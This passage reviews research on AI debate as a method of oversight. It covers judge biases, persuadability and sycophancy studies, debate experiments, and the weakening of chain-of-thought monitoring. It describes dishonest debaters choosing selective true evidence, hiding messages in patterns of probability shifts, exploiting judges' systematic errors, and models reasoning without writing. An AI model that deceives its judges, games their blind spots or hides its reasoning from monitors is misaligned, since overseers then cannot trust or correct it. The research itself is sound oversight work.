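Even without these problems, debaters who aim for a correct verdict can still choose which true statements to make, how to frame them and what order to put them in. Holland and colleagues' simplest example is a program that searches a list for a marked entry by trying positions at random. If one half of the list has three marked entries and the other has one, all four are correct answers, but the program returns one from the half with three 75% of the time. Someone who only wanted a marked entry therefore also gets evidence about where most of them are.

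A debater can make such choices deliberately. Suppose the unsafe bridge in Holland and colleagues' example has ten serious faults, five from neglected maintenance and five from its original design, and any two would prove that it is unsafe. A proposer who names two maintenance faults wins with true statements, and the judge may conclude that the owner was negligent. The critic has little reason to correct this impression, because its job is to argue that the bridge is safe and mentioning the design faults would only help the proposer.

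In doubly-efficient debate, the proposer can also hint at a fact that the judge never asked about by shifting the probabilities it states. Holland and colleagues prove that the information revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the shift, until little is left to reveal. The theorem covers how much information leaks, whether or not the judge notices it, but not whether the judge comes to believe something false, as could happen with the bridge.

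The proposed check lets the critic object to the average shift over a window of recent steps. Chance errors tend to cancel in an average while a steady shift remains, so the judge can tighten the tolerance by a factor of √*N* for a window of *N* steps. An honest proposer defending a true claim still wins at least three debates in five, while a proposer whose steady shift is large enough for the check to catch wins at most one in 150.

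The window has to be long to help much. When *K*, the measure of how strongly the outcome depends on individual answers, is 1, a shift below 1/2,400 barely affects the proposer's chance of winning under the original rules. The new guarantee covers shifts that small only if the window is longer than 256 steps. With 400 steps, it covers shifts of 1/3,000 or more, but the judge has to find out how people would answer at all 400 steps instead of one.

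Holland and colleagues say that the check limits the strategy they studied but doesn't stop a transcript from revealing other things. For example, a proposer could alternately raise and lower its probabilities. The average shift would stay near zero, but the order of the shifts could still carry a message. The check also needs a number to compare with people's answers. No such number exists for the choice between a maintenance fault and a design fault, so the check can't detect the selective evidence in the bridge debate.

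### An argument is not a report of the model's reasoning

The proposer's argument about the bridge may have nothing to do with how the proposer reached its conclusion. Zhang and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, which accurately describe how the model arrived at its answer. Models' explanations are often unfaithful and can leave out something that influenced the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore aim for what they call verifiability without transparency, where a person checks the content of an argument without treating it as a description of the model's inner workings.

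Debate can work in the same way. If a proposer argues that 91 is composite because it equals 7 × 13, the argument is sound whether the proposer remembered the answer, guessed it or found the factors after deciding.

Another approach to oversight does depend on how the model reasons. Many models write out a chain of thought as they work toward an answer, and overseers can read it for signs of bad intentions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended this monitoring but warned that the opportunity to do it might be fragile.

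*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran on leading models before their release. Many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour seem to be weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news account of the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

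The institute also found that recent models are better at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle over tens of thousands of words. Its report has no data on how often models leave content out in ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without writing to better base models, which suggests that the trend will continue as models improve.

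Unwritten reasoning is less of a problem for debate than for someone reading a chain of thought. A model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything can still write out a solution afterwards, and a critic can attack that solution line by line. Writing it out may be difficult if the model reached the answer through shortcuts that are hard to explain, but the judge doesn't need to know the shortcuts.

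A debater's statements about its own actions are harder to check. If a proposer writes that it searched 10,000 court rulings and found none against its position, a critic can refute the conclusion by producing a contrary ruling. If the critic produces nothing, the judge still doesn't know whether either of them searched properly. A log of the search kept by other software would help, because the judge wouldn't have to rely on the proposer's own account.

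A judge who reads only the debaters' arguments also can't know their motives. In the bridge debate, the proposer might have picked the maintenance faults to blame the owner, or because they came first in the file. The proposer's private reasoning might have revealed which, but overseers can rely on such reasoning less and less as models learn to do more of their thinking without writing it down.

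## Why judges weigh plausibility instead of soundness

A judge has to decide which debater to believe, and an argument can be easy to believe without being sound. For example, a debater might argue that some roses fade quickly because all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly. The premises and conclusion are true, but the argument is invalid because the flowers that fade quickly could all be poppies. The mistake is obvious when a debater uses the same reasoning to argue that some whales climb trees because all whales are mammals and some mammals climb trees.

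Readers catch the mistake in the argument about whales because its absurd conclusion makes them look for one, but they have no such reason to check the argument about roses. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable rather than because it follows from the premises.

In a debate about roses, belief bias would do no harm, because the judge only has to decide whether the claim is true, and roses do fade quickly. It does harm when the truth is hard to believe. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether, in a group of 23 people, it is more likely than not that two share a birthday. The dishonest debater says it isn't, because 23 people can cover only about 6 per cent of the days in a year. The honest debater says it is, because the chance that all 23 birthdays differ is

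(364/365) × (363/365) × ... × (343/365) = 0.493

if every day is equally likely. That leaves a 50.7 per cent chance of at least one match. The first argument takes five seconds to read and sounds right. To check the second, the judge has to multiply 22 fractions and understand why they are the right ones.

The honest debater could add that 23 people form 253 pairs, each with a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday. This doesn't give the exact probability, but it makes the right answer much easier to believe. Honest debaters therefore also have to make their arguments plausible, and a judge who can't do the calculation may have to compare two arguments that both sound reasonable.

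### How often people and models make this mistake

Professional training doesn't protect human judges from such errors. *Man and machine* (2026) lists controlled experiments in which jurors and magistrates read descriptions of cases. They favoured evidence that fitted what they already believed, shifted their estimates towards a number they had just heard, and decided differently when the same facts were worded differently.

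Judges make similar errors in debates. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates that their human judges had got wrong and recorded what had contributed to each error. Most often, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. The next most common mistake was following a false intuition that the dishonest debater had appealed to. Less often, judges based their decision on a debater's style.

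Debaters are sometimes more at fault than the judge for a wrong verdict. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), most wrong verdicts in debates resulted mainly from a poor performance by the debater with the right answer. Poorly chosen quotations contributed more than twice as often as inattentive judging. If neither debater quotes the decisive sentence, the judge can only assess how plausible the arguments seem.

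In other debates, the judge had the information it needed to decide correctly but didn't use it. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates on a test of logical deduction that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, although the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, only one of 12 wrong verdicts came from a logical error by the judge. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater read it in a way that supported its own answer.

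Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at detecting flaws. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested whether adding flaws to responses changed judges' verdicts. The median language model judge from 2026 changed its verdict on 93 per cent of the flawed responses. Part of the remaining 7 per cent is noise, since a judge that sometimes switches verdicts at random can detect a flaw and still repeat its first verdict.

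Some superficial cues have also lost much of their influence. Elasky and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which model judges favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they had written themselves. In the 2026 tests, the median judge kept its verdict 98 per cent of the time when tested for a preference for length. Position still matters, though. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), stronger judges are less biased than weaker ones, but one strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

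A current model would therefore rarely fall for a short fallacy like the one about roses. But the 93 per cent is an average over flaws that experimenters chose, and a dishonest debater would look for the kinds the judge misses.

### Reading is cheaper than checking

Relying on plausibility is often sensible, because plausible arguments really are sound more often than implausible ones. Suppose that in some field 90 per cent of sound arguments seem plausible to a judge, and so do 30 per cent of unsound ones. If half of all arguments are sound, a plausible argument is sound with probability

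0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75

A judge who has no time to check anything does much better by following this cue than by guessing.

Plausibility stops being a useful cue to soundness once debaters select their arguments for it. Suppose each debater drafts ten arguments and submits the most plausible one. If each of a dishonest debater's drafts independently has a 30 per cent chance of being plausible, the probability that at least one is plausible is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. An honest debater practically always has a plausible argument. A plausible argument is then sound only 51 per cent of the time, even though the judge is as good as before at telling plausible arguments from implausible ones.

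The other cues that readers use have the same weakness. Long answers usually take more work, fluent writers often understand their subject, and people who cite authorities or speak confidently often have a reason to. Readers can notice these cues at a glance, but a language model can easily produce length, fluency and confidence whether its claim is true or false. It can't change the judge's prior beliefs, but it can choose the false answer that fits them best, as with the 6 per cent of the year in the birthday debate.

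An opponent can expose the flaw, but the judge then has to decide whether the objection is right, which raises the same problem. So an objection helps most when it is easier to check than the argument it attacks. For example, if the opponent says that a program returns 7 when the input is 0 and should return 0, the judge can work through that claim in a minute, whereas a complaint that the program is badly designed gives the judge another opinion to weigh.

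### Twenty AI judges and four advocates

Disputes in court often have no such small check, so the advocate's skill may matter more. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much it matters in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, which extends their shorter paper *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*. They took 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in which at least one appeal judge had dissented. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. In each trial, a judge model read the facts and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, and decided the case. The study used 20 judge set-ups, some of which were the same model with more or less room to reason.

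Every advocate argued for either side at random. If the judges paid no attention to the quality of the advocacy, each advocate would win about half its cases. Suttle and Lillis therefore measured a judge's persuadability as the distance from one half:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25.

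The judge could be persuaded to some extent in all 20 set-ups. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of cases, depending on the judge. For the pair of advocates with the largest gap, the stronger one won between 63 and over 90 per cent. The lower averages overstate the effect somewhat, because the formula counts departures from 50 per cent in either direction. With about 100 trials per pair, the more successful advocate would win about 54 per cent of cases on average even if the judge chose at random.

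These figures are not error rates, because experienced judges had disagreed about every case and there was no agreed right answer. A good judge should sometimes follow the better argument, but the worry is that some judges follow the more skilled advocate instead. Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, that the more persuadable a judge is, the greater the advantage for whoever can afford the best advocate.

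Suttle and Lillis tested whether the stronger advocates won on legal content or on presentation by giving all four a summary of the arguments that lawyers had actually made in each case. If the stronger advocates had been winning by thinking of points that the others missed, the summary should have narrowed the gap. Persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but never by a statistically significant amount. In a separate test, an advocate with the summary argued against the same model without it. The version with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, mostly by small margins. Content therefore had some effect, but most of the stronger advocates' advantage remained when everyone had the same points. They may have applied those points better to the facts, or they may just have written more persuasively.

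The order of the parties has no legal significance, but reversing it changed many verdicts. When Suttle and Lillis repeated trials with the parties and their arguments in reverse order, the share of decisions that changed ranged from 11 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 58 per cent for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. The higher figure is not far from what tossing a coin would produce.

The same GPT-5-nano set-up had the lowest average persuadability of all 20. It apparently resisted the stronger advocates because it couldn't tell which argument was stronger, though without the test of order this resistance would have looked like a strength. It changed its decision 82 per cent of the time when it heard an argument only for the side it had originally decided against. The larger closed models were generally hard to persuade even in this one-sided test, so their stability in the main experiment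 probably came from having a view of the case.

Some models also deferred to whoever seemed to be asking. With its larger reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went against its original decision in 11 per cent of trials when it read the facts and an opposing argument afresh. This rose to 55 per cent when it first saw its earlier decision, followed by a user making the opposing argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users that comes from training models to be helpful. GPT-5.1, by contrast, held on to its earlier decision a little more firmly. Suttle and Lillis think that having two opposing advocates largely removes the problem, because the judge no longer has a single user to agree with, which is a point in favour of debate over consultancy.

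In debates for oversight, both debaters are usually copies of one model, so neither side has the better advocate. This removes the unfairness that Suttle and Lillis measured, but one position can still be much easier to argue than the other, as in the birthday question.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Legal cases can show that a judge is persuadable, but measuring whether persuasion makes it more accurate requires tasks with known answers. Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge saw the full problem and solution, so the critic couldn't help just by passing on hidden information.

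They scored the judges by macro-F1, because a judge who accepts everything can have a high accuracy when most solutions are right. For one label, such as "correct",

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is a correct solution that the judge labels "correct", a false alarm is an incorrect solution that it labels "correct", and a miss is a correct solution that it labels "incorrect". The F1 score for the label "correct" is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "incorrect". If 608 of 1,000 solutions are correct and the judge labels all 1,000 "correct", its accuracy is 60.8 per cent. Its F1 is 1,216/1,608, or 0.756, for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

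Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. Compared with open consultancy, where the proposer has no critic, debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. One of the gains shrank to 7 points when they gave the judge a simpler prompt. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit didn't come only from using more computing power.

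In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right ones about as often as before. The critics typically pointed to something specific, such as an input on which a program failed or a part of a grid that didn't fit the proposed rule.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three pairings, each tested on more than 700 mathematics problems. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100. "Answer only" means the judge saw only the proposed solution, and "first critique" means it also saw the critic's opening statement but no rebuttals.

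| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | First critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
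| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In mathematics, all three judges did 7 to 11 points worse after reading the proposer's one-sided defence than after reading the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues read through transcripts and found that the defence had led judges to agree with wrong solutions. Debate counts as a success in two of the three mathematics pairings because it beat consultancy. But the gpt-oss judge did as well with the solution alone as with a full debate, so in that pairing the critic only offset the loss caused by the proposer's defence. Qwen3-4B did worse with a full debate than with no argument.

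Rebuttals added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings on puzzles and programming, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. In theory, further rounds narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it, but here the critic's first statement had usually narrowed it enough already, or the judge wasn't going to check anything.

A commenter on the mathematics results objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who use both labels about equally. When half of all solutions are right, a judge who guesses at random scores 0.50 by saying "correct" half the time, but about 0.40 by saying it 90 per cent of the time. Elasky and colleagues accepted the point and published the plain accuracies. Debate still beat consultancy in the five successful pairings, by about 11 percentage points on the puzzles, 7.6 on programming, and 2.5 and 5.0 on mathematics.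 Debate's advantage is real, but smaller in mathematics than the macro-F1 scores indicated.

### Checking a critic or believing it

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the first five pairings by two conditions. One is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that has seen only the solution. Otherwise the critic has nothing useful to offer. In the gpt-oss pairing on programming, the critic was slightly worse than the judge at this, and in the pairing with Qwen3-4B it was only 0.7 points better. The critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that alone isn't enough.

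The judge also has to check the critic's objection. A weak judge may instead treat it as testimony, summarising what each side said and then choosing one. Elasky and colleagues reviewed judges' written reasoning and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in 88 to 100 per cent of the correct verdicts reviewed, in both consultancy and full debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 per cent after consultancy but only 31 per cent after a debate. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67 to 53 per cent.

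The critic's presence thus made the weakest judges check less. That may be a reasonable way to save effort when the critic appears to have done the checking, but these judges then add little of their own to the verdict.

Checking also doesn't guarantee an independent verdict. In the later work, Elasky and colleagues compared judges' recall, a measure of how many cases they labelled correctly, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Recall fell from 0.875 with a correct critic to 0.466 with an incorrect one for the Qwen3.5-35B judge, from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss-20B, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for Qwen3-4B. Some of the drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. Elasky and colleagues still think that much of debate's benefit comes from the critic's ability, and that the judge is probably just approving the critic's conclusion.

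This fits poorly with the second condition, since reviewers had found the Qwen3.5-35B judge working things out for itself in 98 per cent of the correct verdicts they sampled from programming debates. But the review covered only correct verdicts, so it can't show how often a judge checked a mistaken critic's claim and accepted it anyway. The critic in these experiments also came from the same family of models as the judge, so the two may have missed the same errors.

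Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one mattered, or whether both just reflect how capable the models were. The researchers suggest that developers measure both conditions before relying on debate for a given kind of task, but measuring them requires examples with known answers. On questions without an answer key, such as whether an experiment is well designed, nobody can measure the critic's advantage directly, and the judge may have no way to check the objection.

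### Errors that repeat

Taking the majority of a judge's repeated verdicts can cancel out random errors, but not systematic ones, such as always believing the more vivid account.

Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Judge hacking means exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of being right. Training may encourage it by rewarding whatever wins. Voudouris and colleagues call for urgent work on the problem and make a theoretical case that diverse juries could reduce it.

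An invented example shows why diversity among judges matters. Three judges each have a blind spot that covers 10 per cent of all claims, and a dishonest debater knows where the blind spots are. If all three share the same blind spot, the debater can beat the jury on 10 per cent of claims, as it could a single judge. If the blind spots are independent, at least two judges are blind to 2.8 per cent of claims, and the debater still wins every time on those. If no two blind spots overlap, the debater cannot win a majority on any claim.

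Real juries of language models may be closer to the first case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that larger juries barely improved accuracy because the jurors made the same errors, and that mixing model families did not by itself solve this. Human jurors share errors too. If almost everyone finds it hard to believe that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday, even a jury drawn from different professions and countries may vote for the wrong answer.

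Some researchers doubt that better judging can be enough for systems far more capable than people. At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, debated scalable oversight with Geoffrey Irving, who led the 2018 proposal and is now chief scientist at a new organisation called Resolution. In gustaf (2026), *Transcript*, Yudkowsky opens by saying that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align such systems. Irving signals strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as a whole, so evidence that a weaker judge can do well in an experiment wouldn't refute it. But Irving's proposal does depend on the judge, because a lie that is easy to refute still wins if the judge finds it more believable than the refutation.

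## Whether debate makes a judge more accurate

In a debate experiment, the judge has some disadvantage relative to the debaters, and the results depend heavily on what that disadvantage is. In the earliest studies with language questions, the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. In later studies, the judge saw the same material as the debaters but was less capable or started with a false belief.

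### Judges who have not read the story

Most hidden-text studies use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Because the stories are fiction, judges can't answer from general knowledge.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 writers to read the stories and argue either for the right answer or for a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could open the story but didn't have time to read all of it. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the story, the excerpts and the arguments.

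Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the excerpts. Adding the arguments did not clearly help, and workers who said they had read the arguments were no more accurate than those who had ignored them. The two writers had worked independently, so neither responded to the other's argument. A follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without arguments as with them.

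Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with a different design. Their judges never saw the story, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. Most participants came from New York University's debating team. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of exact quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies (p ≈ 0.04). Because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers, Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable score was about 92.5 per cent.

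Judges did better in these debates than in consultancy even though they saw less of the story. Debaters revealed 3.5 per cent of it on average, and consultants revealed 5.8 per cent. The improvement came from which parts the judge saw. In 52 per cent of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had not got the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence.

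Michael and colleagues started the debates in February and added consultancy only in June, so the two conditions did not run over the same period. Debate's advantage also disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were then right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as the human experts and often repeated itself. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87 per cent of the time if it defended a wrong answer, but only 74 per cent if it defended the right one.

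A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate clearly improved judges' accuracy when the debaters were models. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, drafted each argument 16 times, and a second model picked the draft most likely to persuade a judge. The table gives judges' accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
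|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |

A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5 per cent, so debate closed about three fifths of the accuracy gap between judges without the story and judges with all of it. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy. More rounds didn't help model judges either, and the weaker judges became less accurate after the second round.

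Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were, for example by choosing from more or fewer drafts. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In the debates, this selection helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one, even though selecting arguments for plausibility can make plausibility a useless guide to the truth. One likely reason is that an honest debater has better quotations to choose from.

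### What a verified quotation adds

In Khan and colleagues' debates, a program marked a quotation as verified if it exactly matched text in the story. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. To find out how much this mattered, they ran versions in which the experts could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone.

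A debater defending the wrong answer can make up a different plot if the debate has no quotations, and a judge who hasn't read the story can't tell. If the debaters can only use quotations, that debater has to find real sentences that support a false reading. Parrish and colleagues' workers also did best with excerpts and no arguments. In both studies, well-chosen evidence helped, while the arguments around it helped little or did harm. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because debates with both arguments and quotations are easier to read and closer to how people would use debate.

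The program that checks quotations confirms only that the words are in the story. Suppose the question is whether a pilot trusts the ship's doctor, and a debater quotes the pilot's line "I would never let that man near me". The quotation is genuine, but in the next sentence the pilot laughs and rolls up a sleeve for the injection. A critic that notices that sentence can quote it too. Anyone can repeat the program's check and get the same result, but readers may still disagree about what the quotations show.

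Khan and colleagues expect that useful debates will need evidence of this kind, such as trusted sources or experimental data. They leave open how well the method works when the evidence is a whole scientific literature instead of one short story. Some of a model's knowledge also has no quotable source.

### Judges who see everything

Hiding a text is an artificial way to make a judge weaker, because people supervising a more capable system may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them. Kenton and colleagues therefore compared hidden-text tasks with tasks in mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models of different strengths as judges.

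Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks. Debate compared much less favourably with direct answering. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than when they answered directly without the text, but not more accurate than when they had the whole text. On the other tasks, debate had a small advantage or none when the judge was somewhat weaker than the debaters. Changing the number of turns, letting the judge reason step by step, or showing it examples made little difference.

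Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges' training may explain part of this. Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions, so weighing two opposed arguments is a less familiar task. Training models to judge debates might therefore help. But based on these results, an overseer has little reason to hold a debate when the judge could answer the question directly.

An example shows how much of debate's lead over consultancy can come from making consultants defend a wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge accepts a consultant's answer 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 50 per cent of the time when it is wrong. With an even split between right and wrong answers, the judge's accuracy is

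(0.90 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.70

If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right nine times out of ten, the same judge's accuracy is

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86

A debate format that gives 80 per cent accuracy is more accurate than the first kind of consultancy and less accurate than the second, although the judge is equally gullible in both kinds of consultancy.

Debate also lets the judge hear both sides. To separate this benefit from the effect of debaters responding to each other, an experimenter can show the judge two consultants who argue for opposite answers and never see each other's arguments. In Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges got 56.7 per cent of the harder questions right with one consultant, 62.0 with two and 65.7 with a debate. On the easier questions, the figures were 73.5, 82.2 and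 82.5. Hearing both sides therefore accounted for most of debate's advantage over a single consultant on the harder questions and nearly all of it on the easier ones.

Debate can still help a judge who has access to all the information. Elasky and colleagues found that it helped on programming problems and puzzles when the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions.

### Judges who start with a belief

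The judges in the story experiments had no opinion before the debate. On many real questions, people already have an opinion and tend to favour information that supports it (confirmation bias). *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats this as a challenge for scalable oversight in general, which includes debate.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged specific factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. The participants gave an answer, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The models could cite reference sources, so they could also give the judges new information.

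Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. The largest figure in the study's summary, a 15.2-point improvement for people with mainstream views, is the difference between the debate and consultancy groups' final accuracy. Debate raised these participants' accuracy by only 6.9 points, and consultancy lowered it by 7.5. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the 4.7-point difference in their final accuracy between the methods was not statistically significant.

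Consultancy did harm because people often believed the consultant, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Only 49 per cent of participants who started with the right answer kept it when the consultant argued for the wrong one. When the consultant argued for the right answer, 75 per cent of those who started with the wrong one changed their minds.

Carro and colleagues published a larger set of experiments in October 2026, with 507 people in total. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about and wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so restricted an existing market. The false statement is that the government funded exploratory research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable. Each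 person chose a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among the 80 who had a consultant instead, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change. The pattern of changes suggests that the debate group did not improve simply by guessing again, which could have raised its accuracy because it started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it. In consultancy, people switched about equally often whether they had started right or wrong.

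The size of the benefit is much less certain. A group of 92 people tossing coins would match or beat the debate group's final score about 9 per cent of the time. The debate and consultancy groups' final scores differ by 9 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to a different claim on the same topic. A third group of 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judged another. Their accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent after, which was not significantly better than chance. The researchers take the similar final scores of the two debate groups as a sign that the benefit transfers. However, the data are compatible with a difference of 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the question remains open.

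No subject experts checked the statements, and the false ones are not always clearly false. For example, the US government did fund the development of a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971, so a well-informed judge might reasonably hesitate over that pair of statements.

### Model judges and panels

Most of the model judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments gained little or nothing from the same debates. Without instructions about what to believe, the larger models already answered most questions correctly. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop was not quite statistically significant, and the accuracy of three other commercial models hardly changed. All three small open models became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

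To imitate people with false beliefs, the researchers also told models what to believe about each topic. Two of the five commercial models then improved significantly, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent and GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false answer may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

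Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. That would explain why their model judges, who mostly knew the facts being debated, gained so little compared with the large gains in the story experiments.

Combining several people's verdicts seemed to help. The researchers formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and took a majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When confident members' votes counted for more, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. There were only 72 groups, so after the debate this weighting produced just two more correct verdicts than a simple majority vote. In other sessions, people discussed the debate with each other before giving a final answer. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent after the debate and 62.2 per cent after the discussion,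 so the discussion did not improve it.

Voting did not significantly improve panels of models, and seven judges were no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer. In panels that did not need a consensus, they switched more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. Discussion helped only in seven-member panels that mixed both models and assigned personalities, where accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Because both varied, the experiment can't show which mattered.

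### How wide a gap debate can bridge

Carro and colleagues think that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters' level to learn from them, and the small open models too weak to follow them. The human judges fit this explanation less well, because they were probably the furthest behind the debaters on these topics and still benefited.

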